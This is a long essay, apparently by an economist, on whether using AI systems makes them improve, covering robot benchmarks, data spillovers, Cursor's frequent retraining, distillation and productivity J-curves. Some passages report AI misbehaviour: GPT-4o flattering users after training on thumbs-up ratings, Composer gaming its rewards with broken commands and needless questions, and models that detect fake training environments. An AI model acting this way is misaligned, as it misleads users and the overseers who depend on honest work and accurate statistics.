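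Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares robot systems across many benchmarks. On tasks that need precision, the leading system made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, and then its odds of success rose 21-fold in three months. Two general language models now rank above every system built specifically for robots. The jump probably came from better general models rather than from data collected by robots already at work, although it resembles the late jump that convex gains would produce.

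People tried using OpenAI's first GPT-6 model, released in September 2026, with robots because it was good at building three-dimensional models on a computer (Williams 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five tries it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that spatial skills carry over from computer work to physical work, though the evidence would be weaker if OpenAI had also trained the model on robot data.

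Some of the skill also comes from the software between the model and the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *Robot-Use Agents* points out that general models also respond slowly. This could make them too slow for a production line even when they succeed.

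None of these tests can show whether data from one type of robot improve the performance of another. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without data from a robot arm, for example, and compare the two versions on a humanoid. Until such a comparison shows a large effect, it would be risky to assume that warehouse robots will produce the data needed for kitchen robots.

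### Police data and commercial software

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, provide evidence from an actual market by studying Chinese facial-recognition firms that won contracts with public security agencies. These contracts bring money and prestige as well as data. To isolate the effect of the data, they compared contracts that gave access to a lot of data with contracts that gave access to little, rather than comparing winners with losers. They measured access by each agency's capacity to collect surveillance video.

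Their method, triple differences, works by repeated subtraction. Suppose firms with data-rich contracts release six more commercial products after the contract than before, and firms with data-scarce contracts release four more, a difference of two. Suppose also that a similar comparison, in which access to video should have no effect, gives a difference of half a product, perhaps because cities with many cameras are also richer. Subtracting this from two gives the estimated effect of the data, one and a half products.

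Beraja and colleagues found that data-rich contracts led firms to develop substantially more commercial AI software. In the 2021 version of the paper, they also found an increase in government software, so firms were not simply moving engineers from government to commercial work. Yang suggests in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that the same algorithm can serve both government and commercial customers.

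This is some of the best evidence that data from one use can speed up another, because the firms had to turn what they learned into products. But recognising a face for the police is nearly the same task as recognising one for a shop. Engineers may also have learned from the contracts, so part of the gain may have come from people. And the number of software products doesn't show how much customers used them or whether they saved labour.

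### Which tasks share learning

Learning carries over most reliably when the same method works on both tasks, as with two uses of face recognition. It can also carry over well from mathematics to some kinds of programming and to science questions, at least in models that have unused ability in those fields. Less carries over from other fields to logic puzzles and questions about tables, or from reasoning to handling soft objects. Training on mathematics alone can make a model worse at following instructions or using tools.

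If these patterns hold more widely, spillovers between tasks in a real economy are probably strong within small groups of tasks and patchy between groups. General models carry learning between distant tasks better, but this depends much more on how often developers release a better model than on how many tasks firms have already automated. Productivity gains could then come in waves that reach many occupations at about the same time.

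Benchmark gains are a poor guide to the size of those waves, because paid work usually combines several skills. Mathematics training raised Qwen's scores on most of the benchmarks, including programming, from 29.4% to 35.3%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 66.2% to 59.6%. If a job requires both skills, and the scores are independent chances of success, the chance of finishing the job rises only from 19.5% to 21.0%. If the job also requires using software tools, where Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, the chance falls from 6.0% to 4.8%.

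Scores on real skills are unlikely to be independent, and developers can improve a weak skill with more training. A better test would be to train a model on one kind of paid project, such as bookkeeping, and count how many projects of another kind it can then finish to a client's standard.

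## Whether use of AI systems makes them better

In theories of data-driven automation, every task a machine does adds to the data that machines learn from. In practice, before a finished task can make an AI system better, the developer has to record the interaction and get permission to use the record. Someone or something then has to judge whether the work succeeded, and the developer has to retrain the model and release the new version.

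Suppose an assistant does a million tasks. Its developer keeps usable records of 60% of them, customers allow training on 30% of those, and a tenth of the remainder have a clear outcome. The model can then learn from only 18,000 tasks, or 1.8%. How much the lost records matter depends on the returns to data, η. An assistant trained on the 18,000 tasks would be about 45% as productive as one trained on the full million if η is 0.2, but only about 13% as productive if η is 0.5. When returns are low, losing records matters less, but selling the assistant to more customers also improves it very little.

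### A coding model that changes every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding model, Composer, on what users do and produces a new version every five hours. According to daily.dev, a site for software developers, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from real sessions. With this training, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

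If dissatisfied messages had a similar fall every month, they would drop by about a third in a year, but if a single fall of that size took a year, few users would notice. We can infer from the five-hour cycle how quickly Cursor can use new data, but not how much the model learns each time.

A short cycle also keeps the data relevant, because the model learns from what its current version does. Records of an old version's mistakes are less useful once the model has stopped making them. A large archive of past use may therefore be worth less than a small stream of recent use, which would help companies that enter the market late.

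Cursor trains on real sessions because simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person directing it. A simulated programmer might describe every problem clearly, whereas a real one may leave out the important part and change the request halfway through.

### When users reward the wrong thing

People's reactions are useful for training only if they reflect the quality of the work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where they didn't. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

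The ratings were not the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have done harm together. The changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A useful training signal can become harmful when it gets more weight. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.67. If approval makes up more than about 35%, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes it more common.

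OpenAI missed the problem before release partly because its checks relied on the same kind of evidence. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and based its decision on the users' reactions. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People usually rate an answer as soon as they read it, when they know whether they like it but not whether the advice will work.

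According to daily.dev, Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1 point, and a question earns nothing. A model with less than an even chance of success then scores better on average by asking a question, even if it already has all the information it needs.

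This behaviour can make the statistics look better. If a model attempts 70 easy edits and 30 hard ones, and users keep 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, they keep 75% overall. If it avoids the hard edits, the figure rises to 90%, but users keep 63 edits instead of 75. Cursor could catch this by also counting how many requests the model completes, but a developer has to think of each such measure before the model learns to exploit the loophole, or soon afterwards.

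### Rare events and private knowledge

More use brings diminishing returns when people keep doing the same things. Search engines, for example, can learn from which results people click. If half of the people who search for a phrase click on the first result, the typical error in estimating that share is 5 percentage points after 100 searches and half a point after 10,000. Another 10,000 would hardly change the ranking. But more searches still help with rare phrases. If one search in ten million uses a particular phrase, an engine with a billion searches a month gets it 100 times, and one with ten million gets it once.

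Self-driving cars need experience of rare events even more. An article in Prospect gives the example of avoiding a box that falls off a lorry ahead. If a car meets that situation once in a million miles, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year meets it 50 times a year. Collecting 1,000 examples would take twenty years. A fleet ten times as large would need two years, but the owner can't safely put that many cars on the road until they can handle most dangers.

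In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better performance produced better data. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for cars, because safety limited how much developers could expand driving from one round to the next.

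Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in many other kinds of work. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so an AI system can't learn it by reading documents. Developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, or even in each organisation. Customers may also refuse to share sensitive records, and the law may forbid it, particularly in healthcare. If an AI system worked at a hundred hospitals, its developer might then be unable to combine what it learned at each one.

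Even when developers can get the records, a system trained on them may not learn what it seems to. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's own diagnosis. Any system that learns from records of human work can make this mistake, and the records become even harder to interpret once people start responding to the system's advice.

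This is a good argument that AI will learn slowly in work where errors have serious consequences and knowledge is private, but it is weaker for work that a developer can reproduce in a laboratory. Narayanan acknowledges this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of METR. He says that truly convincing simulations, or significant progress in moving from games to open-ended tasks, would count against the argument. He would also find an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding very convincing evidence against it, even if the agent were too slow and expensive to sell.

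The robot tests and the Remote Labor Index have since provided some of this evidence, although the best agent still fails on more than half of the index's freelance projects. The hardest part of Narayanan's test to pass is still reliability in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

### Making experience without customers

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect AI to learn mainly from its own experience. They argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know.

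Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. Experience in this sense includes any attempt that gets a response from an environment, so an AI system can gain a lot of it before anyone uses the system for work, as AlphaProof did.

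But Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from the real world over months or years. They distinguish rewards based on someone's opinion of an action from "grounded" rewards based on the action's results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep. This would address one weakness of the ratings in ChatGPT, which is that users may rate an answer highly because it flatters them.

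Grounded rewards can take much longer to collect. Suppose better advice lowers resting heart rate by one beat a minute, while users' heart rates also change for other reasons, with a standard deviation of five beats. To detect the difference reliably, a developer needs about 400 users in each of two groups and has to follow them until the advice has had time to work. A company with a million users can easily find 800, but wide deployment doesn't shorten the wait for their heart rates to change. For advice about pensions, that wait could be decades.

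Developers can often avoid the wait by making data on purpose. The table compares several ways to do this with learning from customers.

| Source of data | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paid experts | They can explain difficult work that few customers do | Each new example costs expert time |
| Simulated workplaces | A model can make many attempts safely | The simulation may leave out what makes the job hard |
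| Recordings of employees | They show how people actually do the work | They rarely show why, or which of the actions were necessary |
| Examples that AI generates | They are cheap if software can check them | Unchecked examples can repeat the model's errors |
| Ordinary customer use | It includes real requests and unexpected problems | Permission and clear outcomes are often missing |

A simulated workplace can be cheap per attempt even if it is expensive to build. If a simulated accounting office costs $50,000 to build and a model makes 100,000 attempts in it, construction adds 50 cents to the cost of each attempt. A real office would have to let the model make those attempts on the office's own accounts.

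In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano explains that the training environments have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes detect a fake one. A model that does might learn habits that it uses only in training.

Cursor uses both sources. Sessions with real users improved Composer 1.5, but the company credits the progress of Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Cursor's customers supply feedback all day, so the company could have relied on that feedback much more heavily if it were enough.

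Better data have mattered a great deal in pretraining, the training that comes before reinforcement learning, even without customer feedback. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer model designs by a factor of 3.7. The data improved because developers collected more of the web and got better at filtering it, for example by training a program to predict which pages would help a model most.

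Patel and Han point out that larger models may gain less from careful filtering because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Patel and Han didn't test whether AI-generated data can replace new human text. If it can't, this source of progress could run out. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is far more complicated than any simulator and that a system's approximations need constant updating.

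AlphaProof's results suggest that this objection doesn't apply where software can reliably check answers. A proof is correct regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. AI systems can improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers even if firms adopt them slowly. For tasks that depend on how a particular office works, developers will probably need data from that office or a system that can learn there.

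### Learning on the job

An employee who joins that office gets better over the first few months without anyone preparing a training course for every task. Current AI systems mostly don't improve this way. They can read notes from earlier sessions, but their underlying abilities change only when a developer retrains them. Continual learning means updating those abilities from experience as it arrives, without losing older abilities.

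Cursor's frequent retraining has some of the same benefits, but it improves one model for everyone. An employee learns that a certain client hates long emails, and that the figures in one spreadsheet are always a month late. Such facts are of little use in a shared model, which could reveal them to other customers. Learning on the job would therefore require a separate memory or version of the model for each customer, and a way to decide which lessons to share.

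Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made this weakness central to a sceptical forecast, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), whose subtitle calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". But he thought solving it would have enormous effects, because copies of one model could work in many jobs and combine what they learned. Trammell expects a similar gain when machines learn from more than one occupation.

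In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel noted that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build environments where models could practice using web browsers or making financial models in Excel. Human workers don't need to rehearse every program before they start a job. Patel argued that AI companies would have little reason to teach these skills in advance if they expected their models to learn at work soon. Patel expected an early version of continual learning within a year, but thought reaching the human level could take another five to ten years.

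The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggested. A company might pay for Excel training so it can sell a useful product this year, even if it expects a better method next year. It might also need the practice environments to develop and test that method.

By November 2026 Patel still held the same diagnosis but expected faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) considers superintelligence likely by 2030, whereas earlier in the year Patel would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks the same approach could work in AI research, because researchers can often test an idea by training a model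 and measuring the result.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still considers current models worse than people at almost everything. Patel says they lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the work of Patel's video editor. Patel's new argument is that AI can speed up AI research without learning on the job, and that faster research will then produce systems that can learn on the job.

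The machine-learning researcher Cindy Wu objects that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty. A model can improve at any fixed test, including in ways unrelated to the ability it was meant to measure. Patel replies that some measures are hard to fake, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

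The video game is a reasonable test of quick learning, but an office job also involves slow learning. Patel's editor may need months to understand an audience, and gets useful information only when people watch or abandon an episode. An AI system could learn new games in minutes and still be poor at interpreting delayed, ambiguous results like these. AI research has quicker feedback, so if Patel's argument works, I would expect AI research to speed up well before most office work does.

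Other researchers are working directly on continual learning, including Sutton and Javed, who founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model already knew. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with a method called continual backprop. Curing it would still leave the problem of judging which experiences to learn from, and that problem, rather than forgetting, caused the GPT-4o update to fail.

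Cotra describes how AI companies might use mainly simulations and their own internal work to develop a system that learns new tasks flexibly, and only then apply it to the rest of the economy. Economic gains outside these companies would start late and then grow quickly. Narayanan expects gradual effects over decades whatever happens inside the companies, because customers and institutions would still need time to change.

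### A sudden improvement in prediction

Recent data from OpenAI suggest that one important part of AI development has sped up. During pretraining, the general training that comes first, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log(pi)

N is the number of tokens and pi is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss.

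Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that better prediction underlies most other advances in AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

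In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the anonymous LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI may simply have been catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then combined two years of research with computing power it hadn't been able to use well. If loss fell at the slow rate for three and a quarter years and at the fast rate for nine months, it fell by an average of 0.047 a year over the four years, about twice the slow rate. If gw is right, that average is a better guide to the future than the recent rate.

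The measurements could also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The test covers only one company's code, so newer models might do well because their training included more code of that kind.

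Better prediction also doesn't translate directly into better work. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect at all (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

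The reverse has happened since early 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but two broad capability indices showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that could explain this. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, so an index may reflect that skill as well as the quality of pretraining.

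The acceleration appeared in pretraining. Approval ratings and accepted edits mainly affect later training, so they are unlikely to explain it directly. Use inside OpenAI may have helped by making its researchers more productive, in which case AI would have improved AI through the work it did rather than through data from its use.

### Copying what another model has learned

A developer can also benefit from the training and use of another developer's model. In distillation, it trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. OpenAI does something similar within the company, training new versions partly on good responses written by existing models. A competitor that distills a model gets some of the benefit of the original developer's experts, simulations and customers without access to any of the original data.

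A developer might need an average of 100 practice attempts to find one good solution to a difficult problem, while a competitor that can obtain the solution needs only that one example. Distillation saves the most practice when good solutions are hard to find but easy to imitate. It is less useful for teaching skills that the solutions don't show, such as knowing when to stop an unpromising line of work. Training by imitation can also damage a model's other abilities, as it did in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

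Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, spreads learning even more directly. Cursor built Composer 2.5 by taking Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and training it further for coding. This let Cursor focus on what its customers needed without first paying to train a general model.

Copying of this kind lowers prices and lets productivity gains spread sooner. It also recreates Arrow's incentive problem, because a developer that pays for expert data captures only part of the benefit. Developers could respond by using their best models internally and delaying their release, which would prevent competitors from collecting the models' answers. Customers would then get improvements less often, but each one would be larger.

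## How firms learn to use a new technology

A firm can rent a leading AI model as soon as it becomes available, but the firm still has to learn how to organize its work around the model. French cotton spinners had a similar problem around 1800. They could buy machines from several domestic makers, but hardly anyone knew how to run a spinning factory.

### How France learned to build cotton mills

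Before mechanisation, people spun cotton at home on a wheel that made one thread at a time. The new machines spun many threads at once, and the first of them alone may have tripled output per worker. Because the machines needed water power and close supervision, owners had to bring the workers together in mills.

Early cotton mills had no standard design. Power had to reach machines on every floor, vibration could shake the walls apart, and cotton dust caught fire easily. Owners also needed a new way to pay workers. Home spinners had earned a fixed sum per piece, but in a mill the whole production line set the pace, so nobody could easily tell how much one worker had contributed.

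Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied how French mills solved these problems, using surveys of individual plants from 1806 and the 1840s. The early owners seem to have chosen the number of floors and the shape of the floor plan almost at random, and their mills differed enormously in productivity. By the 1840s most mills had similar designs. Average productivity rose by 82% between 1806 and 1840, after the industry had mechanised, and most of that growth came from the disappearance of the least productive mills.

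Juhász and colleagues explain the early differences with a model in which the parts of a mill's organisation are complements, so one bad decision reduces the value of the good ones. Suppose an owner makes three decisions, about layout, power and pay. A mill that gets all three right produces 100 units, and each wrong decision halves output. If owners have an even chance of getting each decision right, one mill in eight produces 100 units, half produce 25 or less, and the average is 42. If knowledge spreads until owners get each decision right 90% of the time, then even with no new machines and no improvement in the best mill, the average rises to 86.

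Few of the unproductive mills improved. Most closed, and new mills with better designs replaced them. An owner can retrain workers, but changing the shape of a building is much harder. In the early period, mills that opened later were more productive, even after accounting for their newer machines. If the main difficulty had been learning to operate the machines, the older mills should have been more productive.

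Metalworks and paper mills also adopted new techniques in these decades, but they had organised work in plants for centuries. Productivity rose by 68% in metalworks and 33% in paper mills, with productive and unproductive plants improving alike. Since metalworks gained almost as much as cotton without reorganising, reorganisation probably doesn't explain all of cotton's 82% rise. Better evidence that reorganisation mattered is that only cotton had so many very unproductive plants to lose. There are surveys from only two dates, so we can't tell whether the gains came steadily or in a short period.

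In 1990, the economic historian Paul David described a similar pattern in the adoption of electricity. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required, which often meant a new building. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports that more than half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after engineers standardised alternating current.

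An owner with a sound old building had good reason to wait until it wore out before rebuilding. Each factory's productivity would then jump, but the industry's might not. If factories last thirty years and wear out at different times, about 3% of owners rebuild each year, and average productivity rises smoothly.

### The productivity J-curve

When a firm pays people to reorganise its work, statisticians count their wages but not what they produce. They would count an office building put up by ten people as output, but not a redesign of how the office works by the same ten people. The redesign adds to the firm's organization capital, which is its accumulated knowledge of how to arrange its work.

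Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that leaving out organization capital distorts measured productivity. At first, firms produce this capital but nobody counts it as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later, firms use the capital to make ordinary goods but nobody counts it as an input, so measured productivity is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

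Suppose a firm has ten workers who each produce goods worth 100 a year. In year 1, two of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around a new technology. The redesign is worth the 200 it cost. In year 2 all ten make goods again, and output rises to 1,250. For simplicity, assume the redesign is useful only in year 2, so using it costs 220, which is the 200 invested plus a 10% return.

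| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 1,000 | 800 | 1,250 |
| Redesign produced (not recorded) | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Labour used | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Redesign used (not recorded) | 0 | 0 | 220 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% in year 1 and rises by 56% in year 2, while true productivity doesn't fall in year 1 and rises by about 2% in year 2. An economist relying on the measured figures would think the technology had failed if they saw only year 1, or that it had transformed the firm if they saw only the rise in year 2.

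For a whole economy, Syverson gives a formula for the error in growth rates:

true growth = (1 − u) · m + u · (i − k)

Here m is measured productivity growth, u is the share of total output that consists of unrecorded investment, i is the growth rate of that investment, and k is the growth rate of the capital stock. The formula assumes that recorded and unrecorded capital grow equally fast. If u is 5%, m is 1%, i is 25% and k is 5%, true growth is 1.95%, almost twice the measured rate. Later, unrecorded investment might slow to 2% growth while the capital stock grows by 10%. If u is still 5% and measured growth is 2%, true growth is 1.5%.

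Even a large amount of unrecorded investment matters little if it grows steadily. Investors value a dollar of American firms' spending on research and development at about two dollars, which suggests that a lot of unrecorded capital accompanies it. But this spending has grown steadily for decades, so the error from leaving out the investment and the error from leaving out the capital it creates have nearly cancelled out.

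An earlier study had found that each dollar of computer hardware and software was associated with about $12 of a firm's market value. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used a slightly lower figure, $10, to estimate how much organization capital firms had built around their computers. According to Syverson's later figures, by 2016 the actual level of productivity was higher than the measured level by 12.4% because of software and by 3.7% because of hardware.

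These estimates depend heavily on share prices. Well-run firms may buy more computers and also be worth more for other reasons, and the method would then link computers to assets that have little to do with them. If investors are too optimistic about AI, the method could count a bubble in share prices as a large stock of organization capital.

The J-curve is also hard to refute while it is happening. In August 2026 Syverson wrote that it was too early to place AI on the curve with much precision, and that with other technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade. Weak productivity figures are therefore equally compatible with large gains to come and with no gains. Evidence that firms are redesigning their work would help to decide between the two. The J-curve also can't explain every period of weak productivity growth. When Syverson and his coauthors corrected the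 American figures for hidden investment, the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 became larger.

### When the early loss is real

In the example, the firm's year 1 loss existed only in its accounts. If the redesign also disrupts the other eight workers, so that they produce 720 instead of 800, true productivity falls to 0.92 and measured productivity to 0.72. Better accounting would correct the measured figure, but customers would still get fewer goods.

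The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. If the firm expected the disruption and went ahead anyway, the lost 80 was part of the cost of the redesign, and the redesign must have seemed worth at least 280. If the disruption was a surprise or a mistake, the firm may have got nothing for it. Only the firm's later gains, not the size of the fall, can show which of these happened.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for real losses among American manufacturers. They worked with the Census Bureau on a survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021 and followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 onwards. Their data predate chatbots, and the AI they studied did things like inspect products with cameras, predict equipment failures and forecast sales. About 23% of plants used any such AI in 2021.

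McElheran and colleagues found that, after adjusting for size and equipment, a plant one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use was 1.3% less productive. Without this adjustment, plants that used more AI were more productive, but they were also larger and had more equipment. When the researchers instead compared firms with their own past, between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2%.

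A third method gave a loss of 44%, but only for the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on whether the manager saw a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants without this obstacle scored only 0.08 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their value added was about 6% lower. The method attributes the whole 6% to that small difference in AI use, which magnifies it about twelvefold, and it would magnify any unrelated disadvantage of those plants just as much. McElheran and colleagues don't regard 44% as typical, and the estimates of 1% to 2% are safer to rely on.

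The losses depended strongly on a firm's age. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more AI use at different ages, calculated from the paper's fitted equations.

| Age of firm | Effect on productivity, 2012–2017 | Effect on growth in output per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0% | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0% |

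Young firms seem to have had no dip. A 25-year-old firm, about the average age, lost 2% and then grew slightly faster than similar firms, but by 2021 the extra growth, 0.3% over four years, had made up less than a fifth of the loss. McElheran and colleagues interpret this later growth as the rising part of a J-curve. The comparison is rough because only the first column adjusts for capital. The second column also includes only firms that survived, so it probably overstates the benefit of AI.

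Employment recovered better. Firms with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 added 0.8% more workers by 2021, while the sector as a whole shrank by 1.5%. Firms trying to enter new markets also had smaller early losses, perhaps because they had more use for the extra capacity.

Several details suggest that the early losses were more than an accounting error. Plants that adopted AI had more half-finished goods, which usually means that the steps of production are no longer well coordinated. Plants more than 25 years old also dropped management routines that had worked, such as having ordinary employees review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these routines explains about half of the productivity loss at old plants. The car plant that Levitt, List and Syverson studied relied on similar routines, and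 a machine that predicts faults could disrupt the system people had for reporting them.

The estimates for these routines rely on the same doubtful method as the 44%, so the exact share is unreliable. But a separate result suggests that the loss was at least partly real. *Unveiling the J-curve* (Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, 2025) found that hidden investment distorts measured productivity most in small, young firms. If this distortion explained the whole dip, we would expect the dip to be clearest among young manufacturers, but it was clearest among old ones.

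### Do the gains at large firms contradict the dip?

In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) reach a more positive conclusion about publicly traded American companies. They measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week* that a one-standard-deviation larger increase in that share was associated with 7.5 percentage points more productivity growth over the six years to 2024, and with 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker.

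The two results can both be true. Babina notes in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains build up over several years, so a firm that loses 2% in its first two years can still be 7.5% ahead after six. The firms also differed, since a listed company that hires AI specialists is likely to have good data and plenty of money, whereas many of the manufacturers were small and had fewer resources. Babina also warns that measures of AI investment capture different things, such as building a capability inside the firm or buying it from outside, and can lead to different conclusions.

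Babina and her coauthors attribute the productivity gains to organization capital. In their data, 58% of AI jobs involve building it, compared with 31% of other jobs. Someone in such a job might turn the firm's scattered records into a system that suggests prices. The gains came mainly from jobs of this kind and were largest at firms that started with little organization capital.

This fits well with the losses at old factories. A firm with few established routines has to develop many new ones but loses little when it adopts a new technology. An old plant may have spent decades developing routines that the technology disrupts.

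There are two reasons to discount the 7.5 points somewhat. Firms that hire AI specialists may have been about to grow anyway, although Long reports that earlier productivity trends don't explain the result. And if the J-curve is right, some of the productivity growth measured in later years is a return on the specialists' earlier work, which the firm paid for but nobody recorded as investment.

### What users learn by practising

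Even in a well-organised firm, people also have to learn how to use the technology. They find out which tasks an AI system does reliably, how much background it needs and where it tends to make mistakes. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas expects training, along with reorganisation and better tools, to make the gains visible in the economic data sooner rather than later.

Comparing new users with experienced ones can overstate this kind of learning. Suppose half of the people who try an AI system succeed at 70% of their tasks, the other half succeed at 50%, and neither group improves. New users succeed 60% of the time on average. If the less successful half give up within six months, the remaining users succeed 70% of the time, and experience appears to have raised the success rate by ten percentage points.

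Improvements in the models cause a similar problem, because someone who started a year ago has also seen them get better. People who are good at their work may also use AI more, which is one reason to doubt the apparent learning curve at the company that doubled its pull requests. A better test would follow the same people as they use an unchanged model on similar tasks, and would include the results of those who stop.

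What people learn may also lose its value. Knowing how to phrase a request for one model could be useless a year later, while knowing how to check a machine-drafted contract should stay useful much longer. If most of what users learn is specific to one model, they will keep starting again near the bottom of the learning curve.

### Why a firm may sensibly wait

Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko showed in 1996 how skill with an old technology can discourage people from switching to a better one. In their model, people become more productive as they use a technology, but only part of what they know carries over to the next one, and less carries over when the technological leap is larger.

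Suppose the old method can produce at most 100 units a day and the new one 130. An expert gets 95% of the maximum from the old method and a beginner 65%. Both would start at 60% with the new one, which is 78 units, so at first the beginner gains 13 units by switching and the expert loses 17. Either would produce about 124 units after mastering the new method, so a beginner who switches eventually overtakes an expert who doesn't.

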